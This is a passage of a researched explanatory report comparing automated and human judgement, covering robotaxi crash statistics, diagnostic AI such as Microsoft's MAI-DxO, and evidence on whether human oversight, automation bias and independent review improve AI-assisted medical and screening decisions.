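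The lack of freeway figures is a bigger gap, so nobody can yet say whether a Waymo is safer than a human driver on a freeway. In the areas IIHS studied, 22% of human drivers' police-reported crashes happened on freeways, but IIHS left those out because Waymo did not operate on freeways at the time. Waymo says it has too few freeway miles for a statistical comparison. The cars' best results therefore exclude freeways, where the construction-zone incursions that led to California's freeway ban happened.

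### What is known about other companies

Waymo's results don't apply to its rivals, because no other American company publishes enough mileage data to calculate a crash rate. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) instead compares the mix of crash types across every company that reports to NHTSA. This can show, for example, that a company has an unusual share of junction crashes, but not whether its overall crash rate is high or low.

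Tesla began carrying robotaxi passengers in Austin in June 2025, at first with an employee in the passenger seat. AGI Friday's *Tesla Robotaxis vs Human Drivers (and Waymos and Zooxes)* found nine crashes in Tesla's heavily redacted federal reports up to mid-December, including two in which the car hit a fixed object. A crowdsourced tracker put the cars' distance in Austin at about 456,000 miles, which implies about 20 crashes per million miles, compared with Waymo's 7.4 for reported crashes of any size. But the tracker may be wrong, an unknown share of those miles had someone in the driver's seat, and nine crashes is a small number. The evidence doesn't support the claim that Tesla's robotaxis are as safe as Waymo's, but it can't establish how they compare with human drivers.

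Zoox reported five injury crashes between August 2025 and mid-March 2026, and May Mobility, which runs shuttles in several smaller cities, reported two. Some of these vehicles had safety drivers. In Atlanta, a May Mobility safety driver fell asleep with a hand on the steering wheel, which kept the car from steering itself, and it hit a fire hydrant.

The largest gap in crash data is in China. Apollo Go, the robotaxi service of the technology company Baidu, announced in February 2026 that its cars had driven more than 118 million miles without a driver. That would be enough for a useful comparison of injury crashes, but the Chinese government publishes no crash data for these services. Steven Shladover, a researcher at Berkeley, told Understanding AI that censors also remove posts by members of the public that show the cars crashing or having problems.

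In early April 2026, Apollo Go's cars stopped across Wuhan, some on freeways, and several crashes seem to have followed. Without safety figures for the rest of the service's driving, outsiders can't tell whether this was a rare lapse in a good record or part of a bad one.

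## Whether machines judge medical cases better than doctors

The earliest comparisons of machines with experts used formulas that anyone could work out by hand. In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the American psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared professional judgement with a simple statistical rule. The predictions included whether a student would do well, whether a prisoner would break parole and how a psychiatric patient would respond to treatment. In all but one study, the rule did about as well as the experts or better.

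In *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (2000), William Grove and colleagues combined 136 studies from medicine and psychology that compared experts' predictions with those of formulas. Formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, formulas were clearly more accurate in 33% to 47% of the studies and experts in 6% to 16%, with the rest roughly even. More experienced experts did no better against the formulas, and experts did relatively worse when the evidence included an interview.

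### Why a formula does so well

A formula weighs the same facts the same way every time, but a doctor may not. Suppose a doctor uses age, a heart trace and a blood test to decide which patients with chest pain should stay overnight. The doctor may give age less weight on Friday than on Monday because an 80-year-old sent home on Wednesday turned out to be fine. Such shifts add errors that have nothing to do with the patient being assessed.

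In 1970 the psychologist Lewis Goldberg studied 29 psychologists who had judged from personality tests whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. He fitted a formula to each psychologist's judgements, and the formula was usually more accurate than the psychologist it imitated. It was not fitted to the correct diagnoses, so its advantage must have come from applying the psychologist's own habits consistently. Robyn Dawes later showed that even crude formulas that gave every factor equal weight often beat experts.

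### The broken leg

Meehl also described when a person should ignore the formula. Suppose it predicts that a professor will almost certainly go to the cinema on Friday, but you know that the professor has just broken a leg. Broken legs are too rare for the formula to include, but this one is reason enough to reject the prediction. Medicine has many such exceptions. For example, a blood test may suggest muscle damage in a patient who ran a marathon the day before, which could explain the result.

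Meehl warned that people too often think they have found an exception that justifies overruling a formula. If the formula gives a yes-or-no answer, overruling it improves accuracy only if the formula is wrong in more than half of the cases the doctor overrules.

Modern systems have narrowed the exception. The UK's liver score can use only the facts on its list, whereas a language model can use anything in the patient's notes, including the marathon. If the notes leave something out, the model has to ask about it.

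### Microsoft's simulated patients

On October 22, 2026, Microsoft published results in Science for the Microsoft AI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO), a system that asks questions and directs a language model through a case one step at a time. Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026) contrasts this with most medical AI, which receives the symptoms, test results and scans all at once.

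*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the research, describes the simulation. It uses 304 cases from the New England Journal of Medicine, which publishes them because they are difficult and instructive. The doctor or machine starts with two or three sentences about a patient, such as a 29-year-old woman whose sore throat and bleeding near a tonsil haven't improved with antibiotics. They can then ask questions, order tests or commit to a single diagnosis.

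A separate language model, the "gatekeeper", holds the case file and reveals a finding only when specifically asked for it. If someone orders a test that the real patient never had, the gatekeeper invents a plausible result, because "not available" would hint that the test was irrelevant. Another model grades the final diagnosis from 1 to 5 against the published one. A 4 or 5 counts as correct because a diagnosis that close would lead to largely the same treatment.

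MAI-DxO makes one language model play a panel of five doctors, who rank the likely diseases, choose tests, argue against the leading diagnosis, object to poor-value tests and check the work for consistency. In one case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitiser. OpenAI's o3 model, working without the panel, focused on antibiotic poisoning, ordered tests that included a brain scan, and got the diagnosis wrong after spending $3,431. With the panel, the system asked about hand sanitiser before ordering any tests. The simulated patient admitted drinking it, and the investigation cost $795.

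#### The scores

MAI-DxO was right 83% of the time on the journal's cases, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). Doctors scored 36% with textbooks and online references and 22% without them. On a separate set of more typical emergency cases, MAI-DxO scored 80% and doctors 47%.

The doctors in the 2025 version were 21 generalists from the United States and Britain, with a median of 12 years' experience. They worked by text chat on the 56 most recent cases, spent about 12 minutes on each, and could not look anything up. They averaged 20%, and the best scored 41%. The lack of references is a fair objection, since doctors normally use them, but the 2026 study allowed them. References account for 14 points of the difference on the hard cases, and 47 points remain.

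Most of the machine's skill comes from the underlying language model. *Microsoft каже, що їхній штучний інтелект перевершує діагностику лікарів у складних випадках* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian news report, states that OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 78.9% on the hard cases with only a short prompt. Microsoft's panel added about four points and cut the estimated cost per case from $8,400 to about $5,400. With the newer GPT-5.5, the panel raised the score from 72% to nearly 87%. The panel made almost no difference on the emergency cases, where GPT-5.5 scored about 85% with or without it. A hospital could therefore get much of the benefit from a language model without the panel, at least for ordinary cases.

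#### Whether the doctors had a fair test

A generalist who met one of the journal's cases in a clinic would usually refer the patient to a specialist, but Microsoft tested no specialists or teams. Nori and colleagues ask whether the fair comparison is with one doctor or a whole hospital. They couldn't settle this with their cases, because the published diagnosis is the one the patient's doctors eventually reached. A team that solved its own case scores 100% by definition, so the machine can at best equal it.

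Another complaint is that the system may only be good at "finding zebras", medical slang for diagnosing rare conditions, a concern that The Stack's *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far* raised about the 2025 results. The emergency cases partly answer this, because they are closer to a generalist's daily work and the machine still led by 33 points.

The 2025 cases also included no healthy patients, so Nori and colleagues could not measure how often the system would diagnose a disease in someone who had none. That is a serious gap for any tool meant for the public, because most people with a headache have nothing dangerous, and a system trained to look for rare diseases could send thousands of them for scans.

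A smaller worry is that the published cases may have been in a language model's training data. But in 2025 the system did about as well on the newest 56 cases, most of which appeared after the models' training data ended. This evidence is less reassuring for GPT-5.5, which came out in April 2026 and may have been trained on more of the cases.

Despite these caveats, the 83% reflects a real advantage. In a text simulation, the machine diagnoses far better than a generalist working alone, including on cases that generalists see. The evidence is much weaker on how much of that lead would remain with real patients.

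### What happened with real patients

One of the best comparisons dates from 1972, when Tim de Dombal and colleagues in Leeds, England, reported on 304 patients who arrived in hospital with sudden abdominal pain. A computer calculated the probability of each likely disease from the patient's symptoms, while the hospital's doctors made their own diagnoses. The computer was right for 91.8% of the patients and the most senior doctor on each case for 79.6%. But doctors had gathered the computer's data by questioning and examining the patients.

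The same qualification applies to the most prominent recent study, *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks of a physician* (Brodeur and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave a model and two experienced doctors the records of 76 real emergency visits to Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston and asked for a second opinion. They graded the answers at three points, from the patient's arrival to admission (Michigan Public, *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors*, 2026). At arrival, the model gave a correct or nearly correct diagnosis in 67% of cases, against 55% and 50% for the two doctors (Semafor, *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses*, 2026).

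Among 76 patients, the model led the better doctor by nine, few enough that chance could explain much of the lead. The lead also shrank as more information came in. In an earlier version of the study, with 79 patients, it fell from nine patients at arrival to three at admission.

The model and the two doctors worked from written records alone, so the doctors lost one of their main advantages, being able to look at the patient. The records were also less tidy than published cases. Adam Rodman, one of the researchers, told NPR that the model "works with the messy real-world data of the emergency department", as Smithsonian Magazine reports. The model was a preview version of OpenAI's o1, already about a year and a half old when the study appeared, so current models would probably do better.

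Dan Zeltzer and colleagues (2025) studied 461 visits for everyday complaints at an online urgent-care clinic in Los Angeles, where software questioned each patient by chat, then suggested a diagnosis and treatment to the doctor. Expert reviewers rated the software's advice as optimal in 77% of visits and the doctors' final decisions as optimal in 67%. They rated the two equally good in about two-thirds of visits. These results favor the software, but the sample left out visits where it wasn't confident enough to recommend anything, and doctors may be most useful in those visits.

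#### A chatbot in a clinic

Those studies compare answers after the fact, but Google has let a system talk to patients before their appointments. *Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships* (Schaekermann, 2026) announced the results of a trial of AMIE, Google's conversational medical system, in a working primary care clinic. AMIE took the medical histories of 98 patients while doctors watched every chat. According to Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026), the doctors never had to stop a chat on the safety grounds set beforehand, though they corrected or added to as many as six.

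No stops in 98 chats is a good start, but a system that needed stopping once in every 50 chats would still have about a 14% chance of the same result. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show whether a nurse or a paper form would have done as well. Yesil (2026) notes in *Google AMIE Passes Peer Review With Limits* that doctors still wrote better treatment plans than AMIE. Microsoft's simulation doesn't grade treatment plans.

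The machine's lead is smaller in these studies of real patients than in Microsoft's simulation. It was 33 points on the simulated emergency cases, 12 to 17 points on the Boston records at arrival, and 10 points in the online clinic. The messiness of real cases may explain part of this gap, but the models, doctors and marking schemes also differed. Still, a simulated score is not a reliable guide to how a model will perform in a hospital. Epic's sepsis model also looked much better in the company's own figures than in Michigan's wards.

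### What a diagnostic score leaves out

Someone has to gather the facts of a case before anyone can reason about them. A doctor presses on a patient's abdomen and feels the muscles tighten, or notices that a man who says he is fine can't get out of his chair. The simulation provides these findings in a file, but a system that talks to patients through a screen has to do without them or get a person to supply them.

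Real information is also incomplete and sometimes false, whereas the gatekeeper answers every clear question promptly and truthfully. A real patient who has drunk hand sanitiser may deny it, especially with a relative in the room. Blood samples get lost, the scanner may be busy until morning, and the previous hospital may not answer the phone. The doctor must then decide what to do without knowing the diagnosis, and needs a good list of possible diagnoses to do so. HealthDay (2026) reports a study by Arya Rao and colleagues in which language models were accurate on the final diagnosis but poorer at listing the possibilities. M3 Global Research adds that models tended to settle on one answer too early when the evidence was uncertain. Microsoft's panel includes a role for arguing against the leading theory, which may reduce this fault.

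Errors also differ in what they cost, and a percentage hides this. Suppose 100 people come in with chest pain and four are having a heart attack. The figures are invented:

| | Machine | Doctor |
|---|---|---|
| Heart attacks missed, of 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Harmless complaints mislabelled, of 96 | 8 | 20 |
| Correct diagnoses, of 100 | 90 | 80 |

Almost anyone with chest pain would choose a doctor who sometimes mistakes a strained muscle for indigestion over a higher-scoring machine that sometimes misses heart attacks, because the doctor's mistake leads only to unnecessary antacids. Microsoft's grading doesn't capture this difference in harm. It counts an answer that would lead to harmful care and one that is merely incomplete in an important way as equally wrong. The actual mix of errors could favour either the machine or the doctors. A machine may well miss fewer heart attacks because it doesn't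 get tired, but the published percentages can't show whether it does.

Finally, the right diagnosis may not be what the patient wants or needs. An 88-year-old with a shadow on the lung may prefer not to have a biopsy because they would refuse chemotherapy whatever the result. A doctor who respects that choice and never names the tumour would score zero on the benchmark. Machines can also ask patients about their wishes, but the studies so far have mostly not tested whether they do it well.

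### Why medicine has no crash rate

The case for driverless cars rests on outcomes, since researchers count the injuries that occur when Waymo's software is driving. In most medical studies, researchers only record the machine's advice, and the doctor decides how the patient is treated.

The next large study will have the same limit. Microsoft plans to run it with Beth Israel, though EconoTimes notes that the company has given no start date. Сизов explains that consenting patients will talk to MAI-DxO alongside their normal care, so that researchers can compare its recommendations with the doctors'. This design is safe and will be far more informative than another simulation. But if MAI-DxO recommends admission and the doctor sends the patient home, researchers can only guess how the patient would have fared on the ward.

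Diagnoses are also harder to score than driving, because the "correct" diagnosis is usually the one that doctors later wrote in the record, whereas a collision is the same event whoever reports it. If the hospital never discovered the patient's real illness, a machine that named it would be marked wrong.

Machines already make one narrow medical decision without a doctor, which is whether a patient with diabetes needs to see a specialist about damage to the retina. American regulators have allowed software to make this decision from photographs of the eye since 2018. In the trial behind that approval, with 819 patients, the software caught 87% of those with more than mild disease and cleared 91% of those without it. Risa Wolf and colleagues (2024) then randomly assigned 164 young people with diabetes to either an exam by the software at their usual clinic or a referral to an eye doctor. Everyone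 in the software group completed the exam, compared with 22% of those referred. The software could therefore help without being better than an eye specialist, because most of the young people referred to one never had the exam.

A trial of general diagnosis would have to be much larger. Suppose one patient in 200 comes to serious harm after doctors wrongly send them home, and a machine would halve that rate. Researchers would need about 9,400 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. A big hospital network sees that many people in a few weeks. The main obstacle is that an ethics committee won't let a machine send patients home until there is evidence that it is safe, and much of that evidence can come only from letting the machine do so. Driverless-car companies got past the same problem by putting a safety driver behind the wheel for years before removing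 them. The doctors who watched AMIE's 98 chats did the equivalent job, at a very early stage.

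## Whether a human check improves a machine's decisions

If a machine diagnoses well but still makes mistakes, an obvious remedy is to have a doctor approve each recommendation. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon, 2026) notes that the US Food and Drug Administration, the EU and the World Health Organization all recommend this. For the same reason, a Level 2 car needs an attentive driver behind the wheel.

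The proposal for a human check assumes that the person will notice when the machine is wrong, correct the error, and seldom overrule a correct answer. Toro-Tobon gives an example of how hard this can be. A doctor scanning a patient's thyroid sees what looks like a harmless cyst, but the software marks it as probable cancer. Agreeing may lead to a needless biopsy, while disagreeing means writing a justification, reassuring the patient and risking a lawsuit if the software was right.

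### When overruling helps

Suppose a machine is right with frequency *a*. The person checking it fixes a share *r* of its errors and spoils a share *w* of its correct answers. The accuracy of the two together is

a + r(1 − a) − w·a

so the check helps only if r(1 − a) is greater than w·a. Take 1,000 cases and a machine that is right in 900 of them. A doctor who fixes half of its 100 errors gains 50 correct answers, and loses all of that gain by spoiling 50 of the 900. So *w* must stay below about 5.6%.

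The limit tightens quickly as the machine improves. The table assumes that the person always fixes half of the errors:

| Machine's accuracy | Errors fixed, per 1,000 cases | Largest share of correct answers the person can spoil |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 150 | 21.4% |
| 80% | 100 | 12.5% |
| 90% | 50 | 5.6% |
| 99% | 5 | 0.5% |

The condition gives all errors equal weight, so a radiologist who lowers overall accuracy by raising extra false alarms may still do good by catching cancers the software missed.

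A person who is less accurate than a machine can still improve its decisions, but only by knowing when to step in. *Human oversight of AI*, an article in the psychology magazine In-Mind, gives the hypothetical example of a machine that is right in 90% of cases and doctors who are right in 80%. If the doctors always went with their own opinion, accuracy would fall to 80%. To do better than 90%, they would have to tell the machine's right answers from its wrong ones, and it isn't obvious why people who are worse at the task would be good at that.

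### What 106 experiments found

In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. They compared the results using Hedges' g, which is the difference in average performance divided by how much individual results vary. On this scale, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 is a medium one.

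| Performance of people and AI together | Average effect (g) |
|---|---|
| Compared with people alone | +0.64 |
| Compared with the better of the two | −0.23 |
| The same, where people were better than the AI | +0.46 |
| The same, where the AI was better than people | −0.54 |

Two tasks from one of the experiments show how this happens. In both, the AI was right 73% of the time. People spotting fake hotel reviews scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI's advice, so for every 100 reviews they rejected four more correct AI answers than wrong ones. People identifying birds scored 81% alone and 90% with advice, so they must have corrected at least 17 of the AI's 27 errors per 100 pictures. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

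If that is right, a check that helps today could do harm once the software improves, even if the person does nothing differently.

Results varied widely around the average, and many participants were students or online workers instead of trained professionals. The comparison with "the better of the two" is also demanding, because it assumes that someone knows in advance which is better. A hospital that hasn't tested its software against its own doctors may reasonably prefer to combine them, since doctors with software usually do better than doctors alone.

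Showing people the AI's reasons or its level of confidence made no significant difference on average. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human—AI synergy*, think this is because participants had little chance to learn. Only 10 of the 74 papers in the analysis included a condition in which participants learned the right answer after each case. When participants got both explanations and feedback, the effect compared with the better of the person or the AI alone was +0.30. With explanations but no feedback, it was −0.31. The positive figure could still be due to chance, and no experiment had deliberately varied the feedback, so the benefit of feedback is promising but not established. Feedback would also be hard to provide in an emergency department, where a doctor may never hear what became of a patient who went home.

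### Doctors working with AI

The clinical evidence looks much the same. Liu and colleagues reviewed 52 clinical studies in 2025 and found that doctors with AI "neither outperformed medical AI alone" nor did better than whichever of the doctor or AI performed better alone, as quoted in Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026). *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment*, which also summarises the review, reports that doctors with AI did generally outperform doctors working alone. Doctors did better when they considered the AI's output alongside their own assessment than when one passed the case to the other.

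The bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel and three co-authors argued in the medical journal JAMA in August 2026 that once AI alone is consistently better than doctors at a task, putting a doctor in the loop is "likely to worsen rather than improve AI performance". One reason they give is that people tend to overrule algorithms even after hearing that the algorithms are more accurate, and highly trained experts do so most. They expect AI to be ready to do some, maybe many, kinds of clinical work without doctors by 2030.

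The argument follows from the override condition if doctors keep overruling the AI as they do now, but the authors accept that most of their evidence comes from simulated patients. They make an exception for radiology, where AI alone has not reliably beaten doctors, according to the medical reference service epocrates. Two of the authors have a financial interest. Neal Khosla runs a health company that uses AI, and Vinod Khosla has invested in it and in OpenAI.

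The most cited trial in this debate tested 50 doctors on six difficult written cases. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning, reports median scores of 76% for doctors who could use OpenAI's GPT-4 and 74% for those who could not. GPT-4 alone scored 92%, yet access to it barely raised the doctors' scores. The trial didn't test why, but the doctors may have asked it poor questions or dismissed suggestions that contradicted their first impression.

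An AI tool designed to work with doctors did better in a randomised trial with 70 clinicians. The clinician and the AI each assessed the case, and the AI then summarised where they agreed and disagreed. Clinicians were right 85% of the time when the AI gave its opinion first and 82% when it gave its opinion second, compared with 75% when they used ordinary references. The tool helped the clinicians, but their results with it were not statistically different from the AI's own, so it is unclear whether they added anything.

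*Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found only ten peer-reviewed studies of doctors working with language models that met its criteria. In two that scored diagnosis and treatment together, doctors with a language model scored about five percentage points higher than doctors without one. But the likely result in a new setting ranged from 32 points worse to 41 points better, which is too wide a range to guide any hospital.

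### Breast screening

Breast screening has the best evidence that combining human and machine judgment can work. In much of Europe, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. In the Swedish MASAI trial, software gave each mammogram a risk score and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists to see. One radiologist read those with low or medium scores, and two read those with high scores. The trial randomly assigned nearly 106,000 women to this system or to the usual two readers.

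*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, by Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, presented the final results in January 2026. It counted interval cancers, which are those diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next round or within two years. The figures for cancers found at screening come from an earlier analysis that Sánchez reports.

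| | With AI | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers that screening caught | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer whom screening cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The radiologists' reading work also fell by 44%. The trial met its goal of showing that AI would not raise the rate of interval cancers by more than 20%. The rate was 12% lower with AI, but chance could explain the difference.

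Screening with AI found about 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, while interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings, fell by only about 0.2 per 1,000. Most of the extra cancers would therefore not have caused symptoms within two years. Finding some of them early may save lives, but others might never have caused harm, and the trial didn't measure deaths or unnecessary treatment.

MASAI also doesn't show that the radiologists improved the software's decisions, because no group of women had their mammograms read by AI alone. The closest evidence is a test of Google's software on 115,973 past mammograms from Britain's National Health Service. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that the software caught 54.1% of the cancers that came to light over 39 months, compared with 43.7% for the first radiologist. But the software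 gave about nine more false alarms per 1,000 women without cancer. A radiologist can usefully recheck what the software flags, since many of the false alarms are fairly easy to rule out.

The same researchers then ran the software at 12 sites, without letting it affect care, and found that they had to reset its alert threshold because the new mammograms differed from the old ones. A radiologist who reads one image at a time probably wouldn't notice such a shift, so someone has to monitor the totals across many images.

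A much larger trial, called EDITH, is now starting in England. It will involve nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026). In *'Real potential but not a quick fix'*, the Royal College of Radiologists welcomes the trial but warns that it won't remove the immediate need for more radiologists.

### Why people miss a machine's mistakes

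Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence shows it is wrong. It lowers the share of the machine's errors that people fix. In a 2023 experiment by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues, which Sánchez describes, 27 radiologists rated how suspicious mammograms looked on a standard scale after seeing a rating they believed came from AI. The researchers had chosen the ratings and made 12 of the 40 in the main test wrong.

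| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| A great deal | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These figures give *r* and *w* directly. The suggestions were right 70% of the time. The most experienced radiologists corrected 45.5% of the errors but changed 17.7% of the correct suggestions to wrong ones, so their overall accuracy was about 71%, compared with 70% if they had copied every suggestion. The least experienced scored about 62%, so they would have done better to copy. If the suggestions had been right 90% of the time and the radiologists had behaved the same way, even the most experienced would have lowered accuracy, to about 79%. The readings had no consequences for patients, and the suggestions were wrong far more often than those of software in clinical use, so the figures don't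 describe normal hospital practice.

A machine's failure to flag a problem can also mislead people. In an eye-tracking study of ten British breast-screening readers, the median reader caught 71% of a set of cancers when working alone, but 39% when using AI that had missed those cancers. The readers apparently took the lack of a mark as a sign that the image was clear.

Teaching people about the danger may not be enough. All 44 doctors in another trial had completed a 20-hour course on AI, yet those who received advice with deliberate errors reasoned less accurately than those who received sound advice. The trial included no untrained doctors, so it can't show whether they would have done even worse. In a different experiment, the same bad advice misled doctors about as much when it came from a human expert as when it came from a machine.

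#### Watching for something that rarely happens

People also miss more errors when errors are rare. In 2005 the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked volunteers to search cluttered images for a target. They missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when one in a hundred did. If software is wrong once in 200 recommendations, a doctor who checks 50 a day sees an error about every four days. So as a machine improves, the person has fewer errors to fix and probably fixes a smaller share of them.

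In May 2016 a Tesla using Autopilot, a driver-assistance system, hit a lorry crossing a Florida highway, killing the Tesla's driver, Joshua Brown. *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), uses the crash to challenge the assumption that a system will meet only the conditions its designers expected. The Tesla failed to detect the white lorry against a bright sky, so it did not warn Brown. According to the NTSB, the car sensed Brown's hands on the wheel for only 25 seconds of the 37 minutes that Autopilot was on.

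Brown's inattention was not unusual. In 2024 NHTSA published a review of Tesla crashes with Autopilot on. In 59 of them the hazard had been visible for at least five seconds before the crash, and in 19 of those for ten seconds or more. The review covered only crashes, so it can't show how often drivers step in successfully, but five seconds is ample time for someone watching the road to react. Even people whose job is to watch can fail, as an Uber safety driver did in Arizona in 2018.

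Some carmakers now use a camera to check that the driver's eyes are on the road. This catches a driver who is looking at a phone, but not one who is looking ahead and thinking about something else.

#### Losing the skill to step in

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that automation leaves people the hardest part of a job, taking over when something goes wrong, while depriving them of the practice they need to do it.

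The most direct medical evidence comes from four Polish centres that introduced AI for colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel for growths that can turn into cancer. In examinations done without AI, the 19 doctors, all experienced, found such growths 28.4% of the time in the three months before its introduction and 22.4% of the time in the three months after. But the patients may have differed between the two periods, and three months is too short to tell whether the decline lasts.

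In a separate randomised trial of colonoscopy, doctors found a growth in 54.8% of patients with AI, compared with 40.4% without it. So a patient is probably better off with a slightly deskilled doctor and working software than with the doctor of ten years ago. The loss of skill matters when the software fails, because that is when the hospital needs the doctor's check.

### Whether oversight rules can make things worse

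Ben Green, a researcher on technology and public policy, argues that rules requiring human oversight can do harm. His 2021 paper, *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, cites evidence that people mostly can't do what the rules expect of them, so the rules provide "a false sense of security". Because an official signs off on each case, an agency can adopt a score without having to defend it against charges that it is inaccurate or unfair. When the score harms someone, the agency can blame the official.

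In 2017, police in Durham, England, began using a score that sorted suspects by their risk of reoffending. Officers made the final decision whether to charge a suspect or offer a rehabilitation programme, but the EDPS reports that they frequently followed the score. A suspect who objected to the score would have been told that an officer had made the decision.

European data-protection law's safeguards for automated decisions apply only if a decision is based "solely on automated processing". Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) point out in *Humanwashing* that adding a person can therefore remove protection from whoever the decision affects. The EU's highest court narrowed this gap in December 2023, when it held that a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. But someone still has to show how heavily the lender relied on the score.

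People also trust a system more when they hear that a human is involved, even if that person changes nothing. According to In-Mind, the evidence that human involvement increases trust is much stronger than the evidence that it reduces risk. A hospital could gain patients' confidence by having a doctor spend 20 seconds approving each treatment plan, even if this made treatment no safer.

Green would require an agency to show that an algorithm is suitable and that the oversight it proposes works, and then to submit both claims to public review before using the system. Green doesn't conclude that agencies should let algorithms run without human oversight.

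#### The case for better oversight

Defenders of oversight reply that most of the failures come from giving the job to someone without the time, information or authority to do it. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define oversight as deliberate work to reduce a system's risks and judge it by whether harm becomes rarer or less severe. They say it needs knowledgeable and motivated people, supporting technology such as displays that show when the system is uncertain, and an organisation that provides time and clear responsibilities.

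They also distinguish checking individual outputs from monitoring combined results over days or weeks. This answers part of Green's argument, because people who monitor combined results don't have to be faster or more accurate than the machine. A hospital analyst with a month of records could have seen that Epic's sepsis model missed two-thirds of cases, which nurses could not have seen from single alerts.

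EU guidance is similar. *Effective human oversight of automated decision making systems* (2025), the law firm Fox Rothschild's summary of advice from the EU's data-protection supervisor, stresses that people must be able to overrule the system "without fear of repercussions". Under the supervisor's later checklist (EDPS, 2026), oversight should be stricter and more fail-safe where the risk to people is high.

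The 2018 and 2019 crashes of two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft, which killed 346 people, support the case for better design. In each crash, a faulty sensor caused software to push the nose down, and the crew did not regain control. Boeing had counted on pilots to correct such a fault within seconds but had left the software out of their manuals, and most pilots had not heard of it before the first crash. Better information and training could plausibly have prevented this failure of oversight.

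These conditions are sensible, but few experiments have tested whether meeting them raises *r* or lowers *w*. An organisation could test this itself. Airport security services slip images of fake weapons into X-rays, which keeps screeners alert and measures how many weapons they miss. A hospital could likewise slip in old cases where the machine's answer is known to be wrong or right, and measure how often doctors correct the errors and how often they spoil the correct answers. Sánchez proposes recording how often doctors overrule AI and testing their skill without it. An organisation needs a test like these to tell whether an official who never overrules the software has excellent software or has stopped reading.

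### Judging separately

Another approach is to hide the machine's answer until people have given their own. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) describes a "hybrid confirmation tree", in which a person and an AI judge each case independently. If they agree, their answer stands. If not, a second person, who also hasn't seen the AI's answer, decides between them.

For a yes-or-no question, this amounts to a majority vote. Suppose the AI is right in 90% of cases, each person is right in 80%, and their errors are independent. The vote corrects 64% of the AI's errors (*r*), since both people are right 0.8 × 0.8 of the time, and spoils 4% of its correct answers (*w*), since both are wrong 0.2 × 0.2 of the time. With *r* at 64%, the override condition is met as long as *w* is below about 7%, so the vote helps, raising overall accuracy to 92.8%. A second person is needed only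 when the first disagrees with the AI, which happens in 26% of cases.

When a machine and two people judge independently and the majority decides, the vote improves on a 90% accurate machine only if each person is right more than 75% of the time. If the machine is 99% accurate, two people who are each right about 80% of the time would lower the accuracy to about 96%. Independent judgement makes people more useful, but a check by people who are far less accurate than the machine still won't improve its decisions.

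Berger and colleagues tested the method on ten existing datasets with more than 41,000 human decisions, including diagnoses of skin cancer and of growths in the bowel. In all ten, it was more accurate than giving people AI advice, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points. People whose first answer disagreed with correct AI advice switched to it only 34% of the time. The second person in the tree, who had no first answer to defend, chose the AI's correct answer 71% of the time.

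The method did worse when the AI was wrong. People who had received bad advice that contradicted their own view rejected it 80% of the time, but the second person in the tree rejected the AI's wrong answer only 47% of the time. People often get the same cases wrong as software does, so their errors are less independent than the vote relies on. The method did better overall because the AI was right in 77% of cases. A hospital that worried most about its software's rare, severe mistakes might therefore choose a different method. The tree also needed a second person in 22% to 49% of cases, and the researchers assembled it from decisions that people had already made, so nobody yet knows how it would work on a busy ward.

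In ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish breast screening study, AI served as a third reader alongside two radiologists who couldn't see its results. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes how any mammogram that the AI rated above a set risk went to a joint discussion, even if neither radiologist had flagged it. This process suits mammograms, which can wait a day, but there is no time for a second opinion when a car is about to hit a child.

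### What Article 14 asks of people

The EU's AI Act makes human oversight a legal duty for high-risk systems. Under Article 14, the maker must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use, to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people who oversee it must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it behaves abnormally
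- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard or reverse its output
- stop it safely

A separate article requires the organisation that uses the system to give the job to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

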